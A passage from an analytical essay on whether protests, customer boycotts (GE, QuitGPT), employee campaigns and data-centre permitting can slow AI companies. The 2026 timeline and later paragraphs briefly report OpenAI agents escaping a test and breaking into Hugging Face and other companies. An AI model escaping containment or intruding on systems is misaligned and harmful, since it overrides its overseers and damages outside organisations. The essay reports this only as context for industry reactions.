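Some people who share the protesters' fears think the protests have the wrong target. The simplest objection, shown in the first payoff table, is that a company that stops alone only gives up its place to a rival. Stop the AI Race answers this well by asking companies to promise to stop if their rivals do too, but Stop AI's demand that OpenAI close doesn't address it.

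Other critics worry about how protests affect people inside the companies. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests, raised this concern in 2023 by comparing them with the European campaign against genetically modified crops. Opponents of those crops had no allies to alienate at Monsanto, the largest seed company. AI companies, however, employ many researchers who took the job because they fear the technology. Transformer notes that such researchers have secured concessions from their employers, including computing power for safety research, and hostile protests might make their colleagues less willing to listen to them.

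Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American organisation replied that campaigners should not trust an industry or let it set the terms of the debate. He complained that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good and bad, when all of them are in the same race. The organisers have also tried to win over employees. Activists planning one of the earliest protests outside DeepMind, in the days of GPT-4, meant to hand staff leaflets and badges and keep the tone friendly, even funny.

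Nobody has measured how employees reacted, so the objection that protests turn them against the cause remains a guess. It looks weaker than it did in 2023, though. A former Anthropic researcher spoke at the November protest, and more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter that July asking the government for help in slowing AI development. The protests had not alienated those people, but a blockade or a threat still might.

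Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and that serious organisations would suffer from their association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at the Social Change Lab, accepts that violence can bring a whole movement down, but thinks experts underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways, as a counterexample. The public disliked them and the group said it had failed, but her organisation's research credits it with making home insulation a national issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

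That is again a case of indirect pressure, on a government that could pay for insulation. Leicht's worry and Rogers's example are both about whether protests help or hurt people lobbying officials. Neither gives much reason to think that a company will change its mind because of protests.

Harrison doubted it too, and the crop campaign shows why. Protesters in Europe had a weak point to target in the shops that sold the food. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains followed within about a year. Activists also destroyed crops in test fields, which made the tests more expensive. One British wheat trial needed another £180,000 for security, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that fall must have happened because governments stopped approving new crops in those years, but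 the campaign is one of the better examples of direct pressure working.

Harrison argued that AI developers would be harder to move in this way because they cared less about short-term profit than the biotech firms had. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was expected to lose more, and its investors had tolerated this. A boycott would also be difficult to organise because people used AI for so many purposes and many of them paid nothing for it. Harrison thought that protesters might persuade a company to adopt new safety policies, but not to halt development.

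The DeepMind letter fits that prediction fairly well, since it led to a little disclosure but no change in what the company built. The part about profit holds up less well now that Anthropic has a public share price and enormous computing bills. The company can still ignore a few hundred protesters, but it would notice if its paying customers began to leave.

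## Customer boycotts: General Electric and ChatGPT

In 1986 opponents of nuclear weapons tried to persuade customers to boycott General Electric (GE). The company sold nuclear weapons parts to the American government, reactors to utilities, scanners to hospitals and light bulbs to households. Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988) describes it as the largest consumer-products company doing military work for the Pentagon. Shoppers could switch to another company's light bulbs even though they had no say in the government's weapons purchases.

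### Light bulbs and scanners

INFACT, a Boston group known for boycotting Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries, organised the GE boycott. Kathryn Mulvey, who later directed the group, explained the choice of target in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001). INFACT considered about a dozen weapons makers and chose GE because it worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company and had the influence in Washington to increase demand for them.

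INFACT began its boycott of General Electric (GE) on 12 June 1986, demanding that the company stop making and promoting nuclear weapons. Its television commercial, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*, showed a GE refrigerator full of milk cartons labelled "RADIATION DANGER". A GE spokesman replied that the company also wanted peace and thought it right to support the government.

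By early 1989 more than 270,000 people had signed pledges to join the boycott, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989). INFACT estimated that over 3 million were taking part, and later raised its estimate to 4 million. Nobody could check INFACT's estimates, and a household that switched light bulb brands cost GE very little.

Hospitals mattered more, because one scanner could cost over $2 million. INFACT worked through doctors and through religious orders that owned hospitals, and GE's medical salespeople had to answer questions about bombs. When Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' disarmament group, endorsed the boycott in about 1989, INFACT could name five hospitals that had bought $2.76 million of equipment elsewhere. By April 1992 it listed 34 hospitals and $43 million of equipment, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort*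 (1992).

The Oscar was for *Deadly Deception*, INFACT's short documentary about GE's nuclear weapons work. In it, former workers at a GE nuclear site in upstate New York described safety problems there. In her acceptance speech, director Debra Chasnoff told a television audience of millions to boycott GE.

INFACT's final figure for lost medical sales was $50.5 million. Diagnostic Imaging's *GE boycott ends, victory declared* compared this with the medical division's revenue of about $3.5 billion a year and expressed doubt that anyone could prove the losses. At that rate, $50.5 million is about 0.2% of seven years' revenue. The breakdown by equipment type that the magazine printed adds up to only $36.5 million.

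The figures claimed since then are larger. Mulvey said in 2001 that INFACT had documented at least $75 million, and she thought the true total was in the hundreds of millions because many hospitals could not speak publicly. Corporate Accountability's *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993) says over $100 million. The page is dated 1993, the year of the victory, but uses a name that INFACT adopted years later. The oldest figure is the safest to use because INFACT published it with a list of purchases.

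GE's reaction is better evidence that the boycott hurt the company. According to Mulvey, GE increased its image advertising by 400% in four years and gave its medical salespeople briefing books on the boycott. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to meet religious orders that supported it. These details come from the campaign's side, but Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also wrote that the end of the boycott would be a relief to GE's medical division.

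### Why GE sold

On 23 November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace business, including its nuclear weapons work, to Martin Marietta, another military contractor, for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when the sale closed the following April.

GE explained the sale differently. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, quotes Welch's rule that every GE business had to be first or second in its market or have a way of getting there. A spokesman acknowledged that the defence industry's prospects were also a factor. The Cold War was over, and an analyst told Kramer that the outlook for government spending was "poor at best". GE had already sold its consumer electronics business in 1987, when it had sales of more than $3 billion a year.

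Mulvey accepted that the market was shrinking but pointed out that analysts thought GE could have taken a bigger share of it. In Mulvey's view, GE's decision not to try shows that the boycott had changed how the company weighed its options. This evidence shows that GE had a choice, but not why it chose to sell. Other companies were also leaving the defence business, and GE was unusually willing to sell businesses, so it would probably have sold this one in the 1990s even without INFACT's boycott.

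The boycott may well have brought the sale forward, because GE had more reason to give up a business with poor prospects if it was also embarrassing the people who sold GE's medical scanners. In Luders's terms, the end of the Cold War had sharply lowered the concession cost, and GE then received $3 billion from Martin Marietta for the business it gave up.

### Who made the weapons next

Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, celebrated the sale as a grassroots success but also reported that Martin Marietta had taken over building the components. GE continued to lobby for weapons and supply engines for military helicopters. As part of the sale price, it received $1 billion in Martin Marietta stock and two seats on the company's board, so it still stood to profit from the weapons work it had sold.

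Weapons work at the Pinellas Plant in Florida continued after GE left. The plant made neutron generators, the devices that set off a nuclear explosion at precisely the right moment. The government had owned it since 1957 and paid GE to run it. Fredsakademiet's *Pinellas Plant, Largo, Florida* lists GE as the contractor until 1992, followed by a unit of what became Lockheed Martin when Martin Marietta and Lockheed merged in 1995. Pinellas stopped making weapons parts in September 1994, according to EECAP's *Pinellas Plant*, but the Department of Energy moved much of its production capability to Kansas City and New Mexico.

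INFACT's answer had always been that GE's lobbying helped create the government orders it filled, so there should be fewer orders once GE had gone. This theory is reasonable but nearly impossible to test, because the end of the Cold War cut demand for weapons at the same time. If GE's exit did reduce orders, the effect did not last. Hartung (2024), in a paper written with INFACT's successor, claims the GE boycott as a success but also describes "boom times for weapons contractors", with Lockheed Martin first among the top five.

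The sale also protected the work from another boycott, because Martin Marietta made satellites and missiles and had no refrigerators or scanners that customers could refuse to buy.

### Cancelling ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026 over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public records had shown that each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 pledges to cancel.

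The campaign grew much larger after 27 February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and talks broke down. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label previously used only for foreign adversaries, and gave military contractors six months to stop using its products.

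By 2 March QuitGPT was claiming that 1.5 million people had taken action. According to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026), this could mean cancelling a subscription or just sharing a message about the boycott. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the counter on QuitGPT's website seemed to include anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling. But MediaPost soon reported that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions.

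The organisers' estimate is far lower. They told Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine* that 4.5 million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, provides independent figures. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) and *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) include some of them, and Futurism reported the yearly comparison.

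| Figure | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | QuitGPT | People who joined through social media or the petition |
| Over 200,000 | QuitGPT (estimate) | Paid subscriptions cancelled because of the campaign |
| 295% | Sensor Tower | Rise in US deletions of the app from 27 to 28 February |
| About 200% | Sensor Tower | US deletions above the usual level, 9–15 March |
| 413% | Sensor Tower | Rise in deletions in March, compared with March 2025 |

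A 295% rise means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions behind these percentages, so they can't be used to check the figure of 200,000. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The organisers told Psst.org that deletions had risen by almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's one-day figure.

Frommer (2026) reports in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* that OpenAI's average paying customer spent $22 a month. At that rate, the campaign cost OpenAI about $53 million a year if the organisers' estimate is right. OpenAI was then taking in about $25 billion a year, so the loss would be roughly 0.2% of revenue, about the same fraction that INFACT claimed to have cost GE's medical division. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares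 did not trade on any exchange, so there was no market price to check this against.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. These terms let the Pentagon use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Two days later OpenAI added stricter wording, quoted in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

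TechSpot reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted the original deal with the Pentagon "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly not yet signed the revised version as of 3 March. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's messages that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

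About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. The new wording had come out the night before, so the protest cannot have caused it. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people there worried about surveillance, data centres, billionaires and human extinction. Most of those the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and many had recently switched away from ChatGPT.

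The online backlash is a more likely cause of the change, because it came first and Altman responded to it. But people other than customers were also complaining. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it cared about "placating employees". Amodei was a rival and later apologised for the memo's tone, but employees were certainly one of the groups Altman had to reassure. Nobody outside the company can say how much each group influenced the change.

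OpenAI and the Pentagon also gave up little by adding the new clauses, because the Pentagon, by its own account, considered mass surveillance of Americans illegal and had no plans for it. QuitGPT had wanted more than these clauses. It had asked OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political committees, and it had asked for proof that the company would refuse work on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, the group was still urging people to delete ChatGPT, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

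### What the rivals gained

The Claude app rose from 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January to first on 28 February. Huang reports that more people downloaded it than ChatGPT on each day from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, but by a much narrower margin than before. Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later, and its number of paying consumers grew by about 75% between January and mid-May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

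The boycott explains only part of this. Frommer dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to the end of 2025, before the Pentagon agreement. ChatGPT also kept growing. OpenAI had about five times as many paying accounts as Anthropic in March, and in May ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that they typically used two or three services at once. This makes quitting one easy, which helps a boycott spread, but it also means that most people who quit will use another one more. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that they were not against AI, so they would not mind this. It is a problem for protesters who want all the companies to stop, because the money goes to another frontier AI company.

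### Who does it, on what terms, and how much

The two campaigns suggest that a boycott can change who does a thing, or on what terms, without reducing how much of it is done. GE gave up weapons work and another company took it over. OpenAI kept its contract but tightened the terms. (The Pentagon, not the boycott, had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.)

Both groups of boycotters objected to products that the government bought, weapons parts in one case and military AI in the other. The government still wanted them after some households had changed their light bulbs or chatbots. A boycott could still have reduced these purchases by making every possible supplier refuse to sell or charge much more, but neither campaign came close to that. Platformer notes that Google still had its own Pentagon contract, the military was using Claude to analyse data for strikes on Iran, and Anthropic had recently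 entered a Pentagon contest for swarms of autonomous drones.

Public use of AI did not fall either. Huang projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier.

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is evidence against a broad version of the argument, because the number of field trials fell after supermarkets dropped modified ingredients. But in that case shoppers were refusing the disputed product itself, and they could switch to ordinary food rather than to another company's modified crops. The argument is therefore strongest when someone other than the boycotters pays for the disputed work, or when every substitute has the same fault.

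Within those limits, some discoveries would still count against it, such as records showing that the government cancelled or delayed a weapon because it could not replace GE, or ordered fewer parts because the new contractor charged more. For OpenAI, it would be enough to learn that the Pentagon had dropped a planned surveillance programme because of the new clauses and had not taken it to another supplier. The distinction between terms and amounts is less clear here, because OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and if all of them insisted on an effective ban, there would be less surveillance.

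A boycott of every chatbot at once would be a harder test of this argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for one on 9 September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the companies were doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. People who joined it could not switch to Claude or Gemini. The argument that such a boycott would test would be wrong about AI if customers left and, as a result, both the total hours people spend on these services and the companies' total spending on training new models fell.

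## Engineers and employees who turned on their own companies

In February 1976, ten years before the boycott of GE, three of the company's engineers resigned together and called in the press. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were middle managers in its nuclear division in San Jose, California. According to Time, they planned to work full time for a measure on the state's June ballot that would curb the building of new reactors.

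### Three engineers leave General Electric

Minor's reasons for resigning went well beyond engineering. In a resignation letter that a New Zealand student newspaper reprinted that September, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons now endangered all life on the planet. Minor also warned that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and that a uranium shortage would push the industry towards plutonium.

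Bridenbaugh's complaint was narrower and concerned the Mark I, the containment structure around many of GE's reactors. He had led the company's review of it in 1975. If a pipe broke, steam would rush into a pool of water and condense, and new tests showed that this would strike the structure harder than its designers had allowed for. Bridenbaugh thought the plants should shut down until their owners had checked them, but GE and the utilities kept them running. All three engineers had ties to Creative Initiative, a spiritual and educational group in Palo Alto that campaigned for the ballot measure, and supporters of nuclear power used this to question their judgement.

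On 18 February they testified before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, alongside an engineer who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chairman, Senator John Pastore, had invited them, although he had been the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades, according to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*. The three told the committee that so many defects had built up in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants that an accident was certain, and that "the only question is when, and where."

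GE did not change course. Federal regulators let the Mark I plants run while their owners studied the problem, and the owners strengthened the structures over the following years. In June, Californians rejected the ballot measure by about two to one. But just before the vote, the state legislature had passed milder laws, including one that bars new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste. The federal government has still not done so, and nobody has started building a reactor in California since.

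The engineers were responsible for only a small part of that result. Legislators had begun hearings on the ballot measure the previous autumn, before anyone resigned, and they wanted to offer voters a less drastic alternative. The resignations probably made the measure look more likely to pass, which gave the legislators a reason to hurry.

The three were more useful to the opponents of nuclear power in later years, when they set up a consulting firm and testified for Suffolk County against the Shoreham plant, and for California's governor in the hearings after the design error at Diablo Canyon. Governments that wanted to challenge reactors needed people who knew how companies built them, and few such people worked outside the industry.

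### Microsoft cuts off a customer

Microsoft's decision in 2025 to stop providing some services to the Israeli military is the clearest recent case of a technology company yielding to a campaign by its own staff. Since 2024 a group of current and former workers called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service) had demanded that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two of the organisers after a vigil at its headquarters in October 2024. Two employees who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025 also lost their jobs. In May the company said a review had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

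On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres. The reporters used leaked company documents and sources in both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by an outside law firm.

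The biggest protests came after that. On 20 August police arrested 18 people at an encampment on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. On 26 August seven people occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and livestreamed it until police removed them. Two of the seven were current employees, and Microsoft fired both the next day. It soon dismissed two more workers who had joined the protests.

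On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information the company could not see, because Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' data.

Most of the credit should go to the reporters and their sources, with a smaller share for the protesters. The occupation of Smith's office can't have caused the second review, which had begun 11 days earlier. By then the workers' campaign had run for more than a year and had obtained only a review that cleared the company. The reporters identified a specific use of the service that broke Microsoft's own rules against mass surveillance of civilians. But they could not have published it without sources inside Microsoft, whom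 the campaign may have encouraged to talk. The campaign also made it harder for the company to let the second review drag on.

Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, so the campaign got only a small part of what it had demanded. As with GE's weapons work, another supplier was available. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon.

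### Google gives up Project Maven and then its pledge

In 2018, Google employees protested the company's contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees asked the company in a letter to leave the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

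The campaign was in a strong position, though no regulator or court had intervened. The contract was worth only about $9 million to Google at first, though managers hoped it would later bring in much more, and the company was competing hard for AI researchers. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was low, and losing staff would have been expensive.

The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and by March 2026 it was demonstrating a version of Maven that did far more than sort drone video. Google's attitude also changed. In April 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after employees had won that concession.

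Google's staff tried again in 2026, after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting the military use of its AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at the two companies had urged their employers to resist similar pressure. OpenAI took the Pentagon contract anyway, though it soon tightened the contract's wording on surveillance.

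### The letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

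The open letter from frontier lab employees had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and passed 1,200 the next. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures by the evening of 28 July | Share who signed |
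|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is therefore hard to say the signatories turned on their employers in the way the Maven protesters had.

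The companies could easily endorse the letter because it did not require them to do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules, rather than a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft but thought that many of its best-known signatories would not have signed a stronger version.

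That defence is partly convincing. The White House could more easily have ignored a letter from a few hundred junior researchers demanding a halt. But to get famous names, the signatories settled for a request so mild that nobody can tell whether a company has complied with it.

### Resigning from Anthropic

In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views within days.

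According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon spent three years at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and at OpenAI before that, so the three years probably cover both jobs. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He thought colleagues sometimes exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on.

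Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This was a highly unusual admission for a current employee, and it is hard to imagine anyone at GE answering Bridenbaugh that way in 1976. Hubinger's reply also made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

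### Executives ask to slow down

A few days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The essay sets out three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments because some of this coordination might otherwise be illegal. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

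Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting in evaluators. That is a small burden compared with delaying a model, so Luders's theory would predict this choice. The two steps that would slow the company down both depend on other people.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, and Hassabis supported it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company might want everyone to slow down at once because that would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Amodei's concern may still be genuine, as Karpf granted, but this incentive is a good reason to want someone other than the leading company to set the pace.

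In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider powers to pace AI development. By then outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also argues that what Anthropic regards as responsible practice is still "woefully inadequate".

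### Protests, incidents and calls for a slowdown in 2026

The street protests, safety incidents and executives' statements came so close together in 2026 that almost any of them could look like the cause of whatever followed it.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Dozens of people march to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Protesters |
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its model Mythos can find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades | Company |
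| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause | Company |
| 11 July | Hundreds march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Protesters |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked at least two companies | Company |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 people sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House | Executive |
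| 4 September | The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urge the companies to slow down together | Legislators |
| About 9 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Employee |
| 12–13 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | Executive |
| 20 October | Opponents of AI hold a walkout in 50 cities | Protesters |
| 19 November | More than 100 people rally at Anthropic | Protesters |
| November | Amodei proposes a law | Executive |

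The employees' letter came out 17 days after the July march, but the people involved give reasons other than the march. Fortune (2026) reported that a wave of incidents with rogue AI had prompted the letter. Altman described the break-in at Hugging Face as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei wrote in his September essay that he had changed his mind because of the same break-in and the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself. The state lawmakers, whose letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published, also called the models' behaviour a warning shot.

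*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) collects the public comments that seventy signatories added on the first day, along with their names. None of the seventy mentions the street protests. Several write about the race between companies or how much of their own work AI now does. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the Hugging Face break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

No executive or signatory appears to have credited the protesters in public, but that doesn't prove the protesters had no influence. Executives who thanked people for blocking the door would encourage them to do it again, and employees who signed under their own names had reason to be tactful. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain everything either, because Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

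The protesters may have had some influence by making the idea of a slowdown familiar. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote beside her signature that leaders such as Hassabis had already supported being able to slow down. Hassabis had said so in January, four months after the hunger strikes outside his office, but little evidence links his statement to the strikes. Amodei gives earlier campaigners even less credit, writing that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

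Evidence of influence in the other direction is stronger. KQED found Coxon among the protesters outside Anthropic in November, and as a former insider, Coxon could tell reporters things that the other protesters could not. The spokesman for the March protest that Campbell covered was an outside campaigner.

Only one event in the table led a company to stop training, and it was an accident, so nobody had to persuade the company's managers that something had gone wrong. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI paused its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

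### Why staff have more leverage than a crowd

The invented AI developer described earlier would lose $300,000 to a month-long blockade and $2 billion if it stopped training stronger models. Now suppose ten of its best engineers resign, and it releases its next model a month late. If that model would have brought in $200 million a month, the resignations cost the company more than 600 times as much as the blockade.

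The company would still refuse to stop training, because that would cost ten times as much as losing the ten engineers. But it would give up a $10 million military contract to keep them. That is roughly what happened with Maven, and it suggests that staff can win arguments about a contract or a safety practice long before they can win one about the company's main business.

Amodei describes a quieter version of this leverage. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He gives no examples, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want. The mechanism is still believable,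 because the companies compete for the same few thousand people.

Employees also know things about their company that outsiders don't. Protesters outside Microsoft could say that Israel was misusing its cloud, but only insiders and Israel itself could show what was being stored there. In 1976, the three GE engineers could likewise describe defects that ordinary opponents of nuclear power had never heard of.

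### What weakens it

A company can fire its critics if there are few of them. Microsoft fired four people within days of the occupation of Smith's office, and Google fired about 50 in 2024. Google would have found it much harder to fire the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter. Employees are therefore safest when they act in large groups, which are easiest to gather around a mild demand.

Money also makes people reluctant to leave. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months before that, so he gave up his. He still held shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that researchers who had quit other companies over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their stock.

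For staff who already own their shares, wealth could make protest easier or harder. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or even billions. Somebody that rich can afford to resign on principle, but a public warning could reduce the value of the shares they and their friends still hold. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though most of his former colleagues still did.

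An engineer who leaves one frontier AI company for another hurts the first company but may not slow the industry at all, and boycotting a single chatbot has the same weakness. The GE engineers stopped building reactors altogether. An AI researcher who wants to slow the whole field would also have to leave it, and persuade others to do the same.

The newest threat to employees' leverage is the technology they are building. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, explained beside his signature that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Claude's base models, wrote that the models were taking over more of the work every month.

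For now, AI agents may make the remaining experts more valuable, because one person who directs many agents can hold up more work by leaving. But if agents could also do the directing, a strike by researchers would do the company little harm. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would then have lost their best means of resisting the automation they were worried about.

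## Data centres: where AI companies need local permission

A company that hands its research over to AI needs fewer engineers but more computers. These fill data centres, warehouse-like buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's staff could work from home when Stop AI chained the office doors, but a data centre is tied to its site. It needs the right zoning, water or some other means of cooling, and a grid connection or its own power plant.

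A data centre, like a reactor, also ties up money while it is being built. Suppose a developer has borrowed $2 billion at 8% for a half-built data centre. Each year of delay costs $160 million in interest, or about $440,000 a day, and the chips the developer has ordered become outdated. Before construction, the developer may have spent only a few million dollars on drawings and an option to buy the land. Opponents of data centres usually fight at that early stage, when a refusal is easier to get but hurts the company much less.

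### The bodies that can refuse

City councils and county boards decide on zoning, and some also own the land or water that a developer wants. A state environment agency issues air permits to data centres that burn gas for their own power. The grid operator decides when a large user can connect, and in many states the utility commission must approve the price that user pays. A governor or legislature can freeze new projects statewide, and a court can overturn a county's approval. Voters sometimes decide through ballot measures. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) counted 17 measures about data centres that had advanced during the year's elections.

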